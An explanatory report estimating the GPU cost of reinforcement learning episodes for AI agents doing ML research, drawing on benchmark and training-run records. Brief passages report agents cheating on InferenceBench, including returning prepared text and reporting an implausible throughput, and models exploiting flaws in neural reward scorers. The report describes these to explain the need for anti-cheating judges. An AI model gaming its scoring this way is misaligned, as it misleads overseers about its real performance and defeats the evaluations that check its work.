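# What a reinforcement learning episode on machine learning research costs, and how many a lab can afford

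## Episodes, rewards and the parts of the cost

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model is more likely to repeat what scored well. AI companies use it to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can usually check an answer within seconds. Researchers have since extended it to machine learning (ML) itself, where the language model either writes code that trains another model or rebuilds the experiments of a published paper. Nobody can fully score such work until the experiments have run, mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), the same expensive chips that the language model needs. A training run usually takes thousands of attempts, so the cost of one attempt largely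 determines whether anyone can afford the run.

### From scores to weight updates

An episode is one complete attempt at one task, from the prompt to the final score. Papers also call it a rollout or a trajectory. In mathematics, an episode is a single long answer. An agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, and it does so through a harness, the software that sends its commands to the computer and returns the output. *QwenGyre* (2026) defines an agent's episode as the execution of a task from end to end through a harness. Such an episode can contain hundreds of exchanges.

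A single score is hard to learn from, because 0.8 may be excellent on one task and poor on the next. The common remedy is to run several episodes on the same task, a group, and to compare them with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns each score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

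Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of episode *i*, *G* is the number of episodes in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second model would need.

If four episodes on a pass-or-fail task score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful episode has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The update makes every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the first episode somewhat more likely and the tokens in the other three less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

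If all four episodes fail, or all four succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then yields no learning signal, as *VeriGate* (2026) also notes, but the lab has still paid for all four episodes. Some training runs therefore keep starting new groups until enough of them have unequal scores, which adds to the cost. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded a run that generated up to 5.7 times its nominal batch in a single step.

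Continuous scores seldom tie, but dividing by their standard deviation causes a different problem. Four models with accuracies of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as one success and three failures. The extra 0.01 may come only from a lucky random seed, yet GRPO updates the weights just as strongly for it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards tasks whose scores vary little, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division.

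A training step is one update of the weights from a batch of episodes. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model R1 with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, a batch of 512 episodes (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Some papers measure batch size in episodes and others in tasks. With four episodes per task, a batch of 16 contains 16 episodes under the first definition and 64 under the second, so an estimate that uses the wrong definition is off by a factor of four.

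Training is on-policy when the model learns only from episodes that its current version produced. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of fresh data using a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. Answers from the starting model and from the constantly updated model worked about equally well at first, but the fresh answers were clearly better later in training. Actual training is less strict than the definition. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches with one update each, so the last batch came from a model 15 updates old. Episodes still go out of date, so a lab can't generate a stock of expensive ones once and train on it indefinitely.

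### What the tasks ask of an agent

Scoring answers to mathematics problems is nearly free. DeepSeek-AI's software compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For competition programming, it ran the submitted code against test cases.

In an ML engineering task, the agent has to train a model that predicts well. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) collects 75 such tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The agent gets a description and a dataset, and submits predictions for held-out examples, whose correct answers it has never seen. Scoring the predictions is quick, but producing them is slow because the rules require them to come from a separate model rather than from the agent's own knowledge. The first attempt is rarely good, so the agent trains a model, looks at the result, changes the code and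 trains again, for up to 24 hours on one GPU in the benchmark's standard setting.

In a replication task the agent rebuilds a paper's results from scratch. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and bars agents from the original code. The agent must deliver a repository with a script that reproduces the paper's experiments. After the episode, the graders copy the repository to a fresh machine with a GPU and run the script, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent merely typed in. A language model then checks the code, logs and results against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. So a replication task can require running the same experiments twice, once while the agent is working and once for the score.

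Starace and colleagues built a cheaper version of the benchmark in which the judge only reads the code. They consider it infeasible to establish fully whether code is correct without running it, and their results support this view. For OpenAI's model o1, the correlation between scores on the cheaper version and the full one was only 0.48.

### The cost formula

The cost of one episode has four parts:

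**cost per episode = inference + (experiments per episode × hours per experiment × GPUs per experiment) + grading + idle time**

For the whole run, the cost of the weight updates comes on top:

**total cost = steps × (tasks per step × group size × cost per episode + cost of one weight update)**

Inference is the GPU time that the language model uses to read its input and write its text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) models the expected cost of an episode using a price per token and a delay per tool call. That is adequate for an agent whose tools are web searches. A training run started by a tool call occupies GPUs of its own, and the second term covers their time.

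The cost of grading can be negligible or large. Starace and colleagues put the judge's cost at about $66 per submission in 2025. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a median rent of $3.49 per hour across 41 cloud providers in October 2026 for a GPU with 80 GB of fast memory. At that rate, $66 would rent one GPU for about 19 hours, though a cheaper judge would reduce the grading cost. An hour on a small, older GPU is worth much less than an hour on a large, new one, so an estimate in GPU-hours should specify the chip.

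Idle time is time when a run has reserved GPUs but isn't using them. A GPU set aside for experiments waits while the language model writes its next program. The GPUs that serve the language model wait while a tool runs, unless the software overlaps many episodes, as in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), so that some generate text while others wait for their tools. Slow episodes also hold up the fast ones. On two simple game-like tasks, Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of a batch finished in no more than 30% of the time the slowest episodes took.

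The experiment term is calculated from averages that can change. Tian and Yang (2026) point out in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that standard reinforcement learning assumes every action takes the same time, which is false here. Training can also change how long the agent's programs run. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model on a text classification task with ordinary distributed software, in which fast programs return more scores than slow ones. The model learned to write programs that finished in under a second but scored worse than slower alternatives. An estimate of the experiment term from the first day of that run would have been far too high for the last day.

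Their set-up also shows how easy it is to count the same cost twice. The agent wrote one program per attempt, and running that program was part of computing the score. The total is the same whether those GPU-hours are listed under experiments or grading, as long as they are counted only once.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical ML engineering episode, the agent runs ten half-hour experiments one after the other, each on one GPU, and generates one million tokens. The experiments use 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5 GPU-hours.

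For inference, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from a machine with eight H100 GPUs serving a large open model. At that rate, one million output tokens take 45 seconds, or 0.1 GPU-hours. The agent also reads program output and its own history. In the runs that Gao and colleagues profiled, input made up 77% to 86% of all tokens. Four million input tokens, at the 52,300 per second LMSYS measured, would add 0.17 GPU-hours. The example leaves this out because it hardly changes the result.

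The million tokens cost little, but they take a long time to generate. A server reaches its high total output by generating text for many users or episodes at once, and each of them receives text far more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* distinguish the speed a single user sees, which determines the waiting time, from the total output per GPU, which determines the price. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a recent model, Kimi K3, at 50 tokens per second per user in its most economical setting. At that speed, the agent needs 5.6 hours to write a million tokens. If the experiment GPU is reserved throughout, it spends more time idle than running experiments.

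| Part of the episode | GPU-hours | Hours that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, one million tokens | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Ten experiments | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Grading a file of predictions | about 0 | about 0 |
| Idle experiment GPU, if reserved throughout | 5.6 | already counted |
| Total with a reserved GPU | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Total if other episodes use the GPU in the gaps | 5.1 | 10.6 |

The cost of this episode therefore varies by a factor of two depending on a scheduling decision unrelated to the task. The idle GPU time is avoidable, at least in some settings. In the *Athanor* campaign, four agents spent 104 hours improving a small language model. They kept several jobs going at once, and GPUs sitting idle until an agent used them accounted for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. Inference was 9% of the bill, a larger share than in the invented example.

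A run with groups of eight episodes per task, 16 tasks per step and 100 steps needs 8 × 16 × 100 = 12,800 episodes. If each weight update takes 10 GPU-hours, the whole run takes about 66,000 GPU-hours with shared GPUs or 138,000 with reserved ones. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, it costs roughly $230,000 with shared GPUs or $480,000 with reserved ones.

### GPU-hours and wall-clock time

The cost of a training run depends on the GPU-hours it uses, while its wall-clock time, the time from start to finish, determines when the trained model is ready. Either can change without the other. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes two runs that trained agents to operate a computer, both of which lasted 1,000 steps and took about five days. The smaller model's run used 192 GPUs, for a total of 23,040 GPU-hours, and the larger model's used 512, for a total of 61,440.

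Running episodes in parallel shortens the wait, up to a point, but doesn't reduce the total cost. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that the wall-clock time for a training example grows with the product of the group size, the maximum number of turns in an episode and the duration of one code execution. This holds if the episodes of a group queue for the same hardware. If each episode has its own GPU, the group size no longer affects the waiting time, though it still affects the GPU-hours. The waiting time still depends on the number of turns, because the agent needs the result of one experiment before it can sensibly choose the next. Training steps must also run one after another if training is to stay on-policy.

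In the hypothetical run, 128 reserved GPUs can run all 128 episodes of a step at once. Each step lasts 10.6 hours, and 100 steps take 44 days, not counting the weight updates. With 64 GPUs, the run would take twice as long but use the same number of GPU-hours. With 1,000 GPUs, it would still take 44 days unless each experiment could use several GPUs.

Using more GPU time for inference is sometimes worthwhile because it shortens the episode. In Morph's figures for Kimi K3, raising the speed from 50 to 200 tokens per second per user cuts the output per GPU to a third. In the example, inference would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 GPU-hours, but the writing time would fall from 5.6 hours to 1.4, and the episode would take 6.4 hours instead of 10.6. If the experiment GPU is reserved for the whole episode, the total would fall from 10.7 GPU-hours to 6.7.

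## Measuring what one ML research episode consumes

The worked example used invented numbers. Real ones come mostly from benchmarks, whose makers tend to publish the time limit, the hardware and part of the cost. The agents in these records weren't being trained, but they did the kind of work that a training episode would contain, so we can use these records to fill in most of the cost formula.

### Six benchmarks

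In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues gave each agent one A10, a modest data-centre GPU with 24 GB of memory, and up to 24 hours per Kaggle competition, so one attempt at all 75 competitions can take 1,800 GPU-hours. OpenAI's o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million over one attempt at all 75, or about 1.7 million read and 0.2 million written per episode.

Starace and colleagues used the same type of GPU for PaperBench, their set of replication tasks, with a limit of 12 hours. They estimate that an o1 episode of that length costs $400 in API fees, which outsiders pay to use a company's models over the internet. They allowed another 12 hours to rerun the finished script for scoring, but the agents' scripts took only 5.5 minutes on average, probably because the replications were so incomplete. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21%. They warn that future agents' scripts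 may need longer, so this part of grading could become more expensive as agents improve.

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small language model to score as high as possible on one test, such as school mathematics or writing Python functions. Each of the 28 pairings of four models with seven tests is one episode. Renting the GPU at $2.50 to $3 per hour costs up to about $30 per episode.

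Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took the code of five published papers, removed each paper's new method and asked agents to invent one that beats the older methods left in the code. An episode has one GPU, 12 to 24 hours and an API budget of $10 to $20, which doesn't include the cost of the GPU.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also list the requirements of other benchmarks, including RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks by Wijk and colleagues. They list RE-Bench as needing 640 GB of GPU memory, the capacity of eight H100s, for 8 to 32 hours, and about $123. The $123 is probably API spending, because their figure of about $466 for PaperBench is also API spending, $400 for the agent and $66 for the judge. An episode that held all eight GPUs throughout would use 64 to 256 GPU-hours, and tasks that need fewer GPUs would use less.

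*InferenceBench* (2026) has the shortest episodes. The agent gets two hours on one H100 to set up a server that runs a given language model as fast as possible without making the model's answers much worse.

| Benchmark | Task type | Time limit | GPUs | GPU-hours at the limit | Time used | Inference per episode | Grading per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | Kaggle competition | 24 h | 1 A10 | 24 | Minutes to 24 h, depending on the harness | 1.7M tokens read, 0.2M written | About 0 |
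| RE-Bench, as listed by Garikaparthi and colleagues | Research engineering | 8–32 h | Up to 8 | Up to 64–256 | No figure | About $123 | No figure |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | Replication | 12 h | 1 A10 | 12 | 12 h if the agent can't stop early | $400 with o1 | $66, plus 5.5 minutes on a GPU |
| PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues | Post-training | 10 h | 1 H100 | 10 | 0.9–5.5 h for two OpenAI models | Roughly $1–$33 | Test of the final model and a judge, no price |
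| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | Inventing a method | 12–24 h | 1 | 12–24 | Scores level off after about 9 h | $10–$20 budget | The paper's own test scripts and an inspecting agent, no price |
| *InferenceBench* | Speeding up a server | 2 h | 1 H100 | 2 | 2 h | $2–$133 | 500 test questions and a judge, no price |

Some of the inference figures are the result of a division, explained below. The A10 hours are also worth less than the H100 hours.

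### Research without a short limit

A benchmark's limit reflects what its makers could afford to run many times. Two records show what agents consume when they are allowed to work for days or weeks.

In the *Athanor* campaign, Zhou and colleagues gave each of the four agents eight GPUs. The team had 3,315 GPU-hours available over the 104 hours, and its jobs held GPUs for 3,086 of them. Training took 54% of the available GPU-hours, evaluating the trained models took 22%, and generating text to train on took 17%. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, the jobs cost about $10,800. The agents' own inference added $1,074 at API prices, for a total of about $11,800.

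Most of the improvement came early. The small model's average score on six tests started at 16 and reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400. The last six points cost around $8,000. Stopping the campaign after $2,400 would have saved four fifths of the money and kept nearly nine tenths of the gain. Choosing the length of an episode therefore partly means deciding how much to spend on the slow gains at the end.

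*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that redesigned an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. The agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours on a shared cluster with several generations of GPU. It submitted about 150 jobs, of which about 130 ran for at least five minutes.

The median job took 2.5 hours. Multiplying that by 130 gives 325 hours, less than a seventh of the actual GPU-hours. A few very long jobs, the longest lasting about six days, account for much of the gap, and jobs on several GPUs may account for some of it. The experiment term in the cost formula uses the average GPU-hours per experiment, which was about 18 here. A median is easier to find in papers, but using it instead can make the estimate far too low.

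Neither project is a good template for a training episode. Safdar and Saadeldin changed the agent's instructions several times and gave it access to research literature partway through. The *Athanor* agents worked as a team and copied each other's models, so one agent's score would partly reflect the work of the other three.

### When experiments dominate the bill

Inference made up 9% of the *Athanor* bill, but in *InferenceBench* it cost more than GPU rent for 11 of the 15 agents. Twelve episodes cost $47.76 in GPU rent regardless of the model, while the API bill ranged from $24 for GPT-5.2 to $1,597 for Claude Opus 4.7.

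Converting both records to dollars per hour for a single agent shows where the difference comes from.

| Record | GPU rent per hour | Inference per hour | Inference as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Athanor*, Claude Opus 5.5, eight GPUs | $27.92 | $2.58 | 8% |
| PostTrainBench, one episode with Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.50–$3 | $0.50 | About 15% |
| *InferenceBench*, GPT-5.2 | $1.99 | $1.00 | 33% |
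| *InferenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.99 | $5.69 | 74% |
| *InferenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 | $1.99 | $66.55 | 97% |

An *Athanor* agent spent about half as much per hour on inference as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *InferenceBench*, but its GPUs cost 14 times as much. The number of GPUs per agent therefore explains most of the contrast, except for Opus 4.7, whose API bill was far above all the others. The two papers' different GPU rental prices matter less, since inference would still be only 15% of the *Athanor* bill at $1.99 per GPU-hour.

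The length of the experiments also affects how much text an agent generates, because it generates none while waiting for a job. In *Athanor*, a typical job that used GRPO took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes, and the agents spent 87% of their time waiting. Starting a server and timing it is much quicker than training a model, so an *InferenceBench* agent reads results and makes decisions more often. The *InferenceBench* harness also restarted any agent that stopped before its two hours were up.

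Experiments account for most of an episode's cost when each agent has several GPUs or its jobs run for hours, while inference does when an expensive model works on one GPU and gets results back quickly. Experiments make up a larger share for a lab that trains its own model, because the lab doesn't pay API prices for the text the model generates.

### Time limits, failures and idle GPUs

In these records, a total that is an exact multiple of the time limit, like the 1,800 GPU-hours for MLE-bench, is usually the most the runs could have used, and is easily mistaken for what they did use. Chan and colleagues tried three harnesses. With two of them, the agents tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions told them to use the full 24 hours. The third kept prompting the agent for improvements until the time ran out or it had produced 500 candidate solutions.

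Rank and colleagues measured how long two OpenAI models worked on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.3 Codex used an average of 53 minutes of its ten-hour limit at a medium reasoning setting, and 1 hour 39 minutes at a high one. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used about four hours at medium and five and a half at high. A time estimate based on the limit would be about 11 times the actual average for the quickest combination of model and setting, and less than twice the actual average for the slowest.

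An agent can also keep working without improving its score. On PaperBench, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour of a 36-hour attempt. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) therefore gives its agents only one hour, on the cheaper, code-only version of the benchmark. In *InferenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with four or eight hours than with two. With more time, more episodes ended in a broken server or cheating.

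Average episode times measured with untrained agents may be too low for a training run. Rank and colleagues found that, within each harness, agents that worked longer scored higher. If that link is causal, a model rewarded for its score would learn to work longer, and its episodes would approach the time limit. Training can also shorten episodes, as when Yang and colleagues' model learned to prefer programs that finished quickly. The safest approach is to estimate the cost at both the measured average and the limit.

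Papers concentrate on the results of successful episodes, so failed ones are easy to overlook. In *InferenceBench*, 63 of 180 episodes earned no valid score: 34 failed or did not finish the quality test, 11 broke the rules, and 18 ended without a working server. In the main MLE-bench experiment, o1-preview produced a valid submission in 83% of episodes and GPT-4o in 55%.

How to count these failures depends on their cause. If the agent wrote bad code, the episode gets a low score and is used for training like any other, so its cost belongs in the average. If a machine breaks down, the episode gets no score and the lab has to pay for a replacement episode. The platform took back three of the four *Athanor* machines during the campaign, which destroyed 23 GPU-hours of work. The loss was under 1% of the total because the agents could resume from saved records. An episode that has to restart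 from the beginning could lose up to a day.

Failures also happen inside episodes that end well. Rank and colleagues describe a 9-hour episode in which Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job that was far too long. The job hit a time limit after 5 hours 43 minutes, with 38% of the steps done. The agent then trained on a tenth of the data and eventually raised the model's score from 0 to 37%. The failed job used more than half of the episode's GPU time and produced nothing usable. An estimate that multiplies the number of useful experiments by their length would leave out that time.

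Someone has to pay for every GPU for all the hours that pass, so a paper that reports fewer GPU-hours than the number of GPUs multiplied by the elapsed hours has left out some idle time. The $11,800 for *Athanor* covers only the GPUs that jobs were holding. Including the 229 GPU-hours when no job held a GPU would add about $800. The GPUs that jobs held were working for about 75% of the available hours, according to the chips' utilization readings. Jobs spent about 90 GPU-hours starting up, and for another 155 the GPUs did almost nothing while a training step waited for its slowest answer.

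Some agents on MLE-bench may not have needed a GPU. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions with one GPU, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be chance. When Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs, they found no attempt to use the second GPU. A stronger agent would probably make better use of the hardware, but a lab that reserves a whole GPU for every Kaggle episode will waste a lot of GPU time.

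Several episodes can share a GPU instead. *DataMaster* (2026) runs four MLE-bench tasks on each H20 GPU. At that ratio, a 12-hour episode uses 3 GPU-hours, rather than the 12 usually assumed for an episode with one GPU. Sharing slows the experiments down if several need the GPU at the same time.

### Benchmark totals, judges and API prices

Papers often report the cost of evaluating one agent on a whole benchmark as the cost of a run. In PaperBench, an episode covers one paper and costs $400, while the full benchmark of 20 papers costs $8,000. The published costs for *InferenceBench* cover 12 episodes, four tasks with three repetitions each. Each episode costs $3.98 for the GPU and between $2 and $133 for the API.

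PostTrainBench is less clear about the cost of one episode. Rank and colleagues report API costs of about $420 "per run" for Claude Opus 4.5, which almost certainly covers all 28 pairs, at $15 each. They also print the log of one episode with the same model, which lasted 9 hours 20 minutes and cost only $4.62 in API fees. If $420 were the price of one episode, inference would cost at least 14 times as much as the GPU, which costs at most $30 per pair. If the $420 does cover all 28 pairs, the cheapest models cost less than $1.25 per episode and the most expensive, Qwen3 Max, about $33.

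Papers often don't report the cost of judging. PaperBench is the exception, and its judge is expensive because it checks each requirement separately, receiving the paper, the full list of requirements and the most relevant files again each time. For each submission, the judge reads about 50 million tokens and writes 2 million.

Starace and colleagues compared several judge models with human graders. OpenAI's o3-mini cost $66 per submission and scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The larger o1 cost $830 and scored 0.84. GPT-4o-mini cost $8 but scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 of random guessing. With o3-mini, judging a group of eight episodes costs $528. They also report early results from a judge that costs a tenth as much.

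Other benchmarks need a judge to catch cheating. *InferenceBench* has an agent read each transcript for tricks such as returning text prepared in advance, and one submitted server reported an implausible 118 million tokens per second. A training run would need this check more than a benchmark, because it would reward every undetected trick and the model would repeat it.

A published time limit may also leave out the final test. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the PostTrainBench tests with a limit of 10 hours for one test and 20 hours for six at once. The system tries out each model on half of the questions or fewer during the search, then evaluates the final model on the full tests after the time limit. In reinforcement learning that evaluation would produce the reward, so its GPU time belongs in the cost of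 the episode. As an indication of how much that might be, evaluation in the *Athanor* campaign took about 730 GPU-hours, or just under 3 for each of the 255 full evaluations if these account for nearly all of it. Each full evaluation covered six tests, and a single test would take less.

API prices can also mislead, because they measure what a customer pays to use a model, whereas a lab that trains its own model pays for the GPUs that run it. There is no general conversion rate between the two, but token counts allow a rough estimate. At the speeds LMSYS measured for a large open model on H100s, reading 50 million tokens and writing 2 million would take 2.3 GPU-hours, or about $8 of rent at $3.49 per hour, compared with $66 in API fees for the PaperBench judge. The two models differ, so the factor of eight is only an indication.

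By the same method, an average o1-preview episode on MLE-bench takes about 0.1 GPU-hours of inference, almost nothing next to 24 hours on an A10. Inference matters more in episodes with more text. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex used 10.6 million tokens in an average of 53 minutes, and 29 million in 1 hour 39 minutes at the high setting. Processing all of these tokens as new input would take 0.45 and 1.2 GPU-hours, respectively. Inference would then be a third or more of the episode's total, even without any profit margin in the price.

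How many of these tokens a server has to process depends on caching. An agent sends its whole history to the model with every request, but a server that keeps its earlier calculations in a cache can skip most of the work. The *Athanor* agents made 8,243 requests, which read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache and added 30 million to it. At LMSYS's speed, processing the 4.5 billion from scratch would take about 190 GPU-hours, and the 30 million about 1.3. A lab whose training software doesn't keep the cache between requests could need most of the extra GPU-hours.

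API charges are a real cost to a lab when an episode uses another company's model. Starace and colleagues gave each agent an OpenAI account with $1,000 in it, because some of the papers use OpenAI's models in their experiments. Rank and colleagues use GPT-5-mini to mark answers in two of their seven tests.

### Three reference figures

The records support a range of about 1 to 100 GPU-hours per episode on H100-class hardware. The three figures below include the experiments, the agent's inference at the lab's own cost, and grading, and assume that an episode keeps its GPUs from start to finish.

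| Figure | GPU-hours per episode | What it could consist of | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | One GPU for 50 minutes, and 0.2 GPU-hours for inference and grading | About 1 hour |
| Middle | 10 | One GPU for 9 hours, and 1 GPU-hour for inference and grading | About 9 hours |
| High | 100 | Eight GPUs for 12 hours, and 4 GPU-hours for inference and grading | About 12 hours |

The low figure matches agents that stop early, like GPT-5.3 Codex on PostTrainBench, and replication tasks with a one-hour limit. It applies when the server caches the agent's history. Without a cache, the PostTrainBench episode would use about 1.3 GPU-hours before grading.

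The middle figure is ten GPU-hours. PostTrainBench allows that much, and ResearchGym scores level off after about nine hours. Many of the measured agents used less, but the figure is set above their average because training may lengthen the episodes and the published times leave out the final evaluation. A full MLE-bench episode takes 24 hours on an A10, which is slower than an H100, so it probably falls between the low and middle figures when converted to H100-hours.

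The high figure has the weakest support. It lies within the 64 to 256 GPU-hours that RE-Bench would use if its tasks held all eight GPUs, but they may not. The *Athanor* campaign provides another rough check. Its four agents needed about 300 GPU-hours in total, or about 75 each, to bring their model to a score of 50. The whole campaign took about 770 GPU-hours per agent, nearly eight times the high figure.

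## Comparing the cost with episodes in mathematics and coding

The middle estimate for an ML research episode is ten GPU-hours. Whether that is a lot depends on how much compute labs use for the episodes they already train on. Few labs publish a figure per episode, but anyone can estimate it by dividing a run's GPU-hours by its number of episodes. This estimate is somewhat too high for the episode alone because it includes weight updates and idle time.

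### One mathematics episode

DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, dates from January 2025. That is old by now, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports every number needed to calculate the GPU time per episode. Training took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, and used 512 H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) for about 198 hours.

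10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million episodes

101,000 GPU-hours ÷ 5.3 million ≈ 0.019 GPU-hours, or 68 GPU-seconds

That is 4 cents per episode at the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek-AI assumed, or 7 cents at $3.49, the 2026 rent used above.

Each step is one weight update, which uses 512 answers. The software generated 8,192 answers at a time, and it is easy to mistake that larger batch for one step, which gives an incorrect result of 4 GPU-seconds.

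The figure of 68 GPU-seconds is also an average over mathematics, competition programming and logic puzzles. In all three, the model writes one long answer and a program checks it quickly, so episodes probably take a similar amount of GPU time.

Writing the answers can't account for most of that time. DeepSeek-AI limited each answer to 32,768 tokens, then raised the limit to 65,536 for the last 2,200 steps. Even if every answer had reached the limit, a server as fast as the one LMSYS measured would have needed 14 GPU-seconds per answer on average. The rest presumably went to weight updates, generation slower than LMSYS measured, and GPUs that were idle while the longest answers finished.

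### Coding agents

A coding agent typically gets a software project and a description of a bug to fix. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, often for dozens of turns, and is then scored on hidden tests.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s for six days. Each step used 64 tasks with eight episodes each, and the published results come from 200 steps. If the six days cover exactly those steps, the run used 9,216 GPU-hours for 102,400 episodes, an average of 5.4 GPU-minutes and about 31 cents per episode.

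More recent runs with smaller models used less compute. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight episodes per task. Each run took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours for 10,240 episodes, or 59 to 141 GPU-seconds per episode.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by researchers at the software company Snowflake, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. Each weight update took 11.6 minutes. The experiments used batches of 128 or 160 episodes, so an episode took 35 to 44 GPU-seconds. Earlier in the same run, an update took 22 minutes because the software was sending requests to the GPUs unevenly. At one point, one GPU had 186 requests while the others had eight each. Better scheduling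 almost halved the GPU time per episode without any change to the task or the model.

The coding episodes that used the least compute come from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each run used about 288 H200 GPU-hours on 7,000 to 8,000 tasks, with eight episodes per task in each of three passes through the data. If every pass covered every task, an episode took 5 to 6 GPU-seconds.

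| Run | Parameters | Episodes | GPU-seconds per episode | Cost at $3.49 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | 660 billion | 5.3 million | 68 | $0.07 |
| DeepSWE, Together AI | 32 billion | 102,400 | 324 | $0.31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 billion | 10,240 | 59–141 | $0.06–$0.14 |
| Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues | 4 billion | 128 or 160 per update | 35–44 | $0.03–$0.04, more at B200 prices |
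| Xu and colleagues | 8 billion | 168,000–192,000 | 5–6 | About $0.01 |

The coding runs differ in cost by a factor of about 60, partly because their episodes differ in length. Xu and colleagues stopped their agent after 35 turns and limited its input to 28,672 tokens. Liu and colleagues allowed 100 turns and 131,072 tokens.

Episodes in three of the four coding runs appear to cost about the same as mathematics episodes or less, but only because those runs used much smaller models. DeepSWE is the fairest comparison with R1-Zero because DeepSeek's model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, close to DeepSWE's 32 billion. By that comparison, a coding episode costs about five times as much as a mathematics episode.

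### What it costs to check the result

In mathematics, an ordinary processor scores an answer by comparing two short strings. DeepSeek-AI chose this kind of simple check over a neural network for scoring reasoning tasks, because the model being trained tends to find and exploit the network's mistakes, and retraining the network takes a lot of computation.

Scoring a coding agent's work takes seconds to minutes. Together AI limited the tests to five minutes, while the official benchmark allows 30, and counted a fix that ran out of time as a failure. The tests run on CPUs, but they need many of them. Each DeepSWE step started 512 sandboxes at once, on machines with about 200 CPU cores each. Liu and colleagues used no extra machines and ran up to 252 sandboxes on the spare capacity of the computer that held their GPUs. Testing therefore adds to GPU costs mostly by keeping GPUs waiting, and a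 lab can avoid much of that wait by overlapping episodes.

Checking a code repair also requires GPUs when the tests can't be run. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on code repair tasks, most of which had no working test environment, so a model with 120 billion parameters graded the repairs. Training took 40 to 50 steps with 2,048 episodes each, which meant grading about 80,000 to 100,000 repairs.

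Cheap tests also give wrong results. Zhang and colleagues audited a popular collection of coding tasks and found that about a quarter of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong. In one sample, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the researchers' starting model never solved. In a similar audit of 17,861 tasks, Liu and colleagues found that almost a third gave full marks to a plausible but wrong fix. A bad test can misgrade fixes in every episode that uses it. A lab pays for such an audit once per task and can spread the cost over every later episode.

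In ML research, scoring Kaggle predictions takes almost no compute, but grading a replication can take most of the compute in an episode. The PaperBench judge uses an estimated 2.3 GPU-hours, as calculated earlier, which is 120 times as much as an entire R1-Zero episode. If an agent works on a replication for one hour on one GPU, grading by this judge accounts for 70% of the total GPU time. Any rerun of the agent's script adds to that total.

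### The dispute over the price of a hard coding task

The open runs above used small models and moderately long episodes. Leading labs train much larger models on harder tasks and don't publish the cost. Outside estimates of it vary widely.

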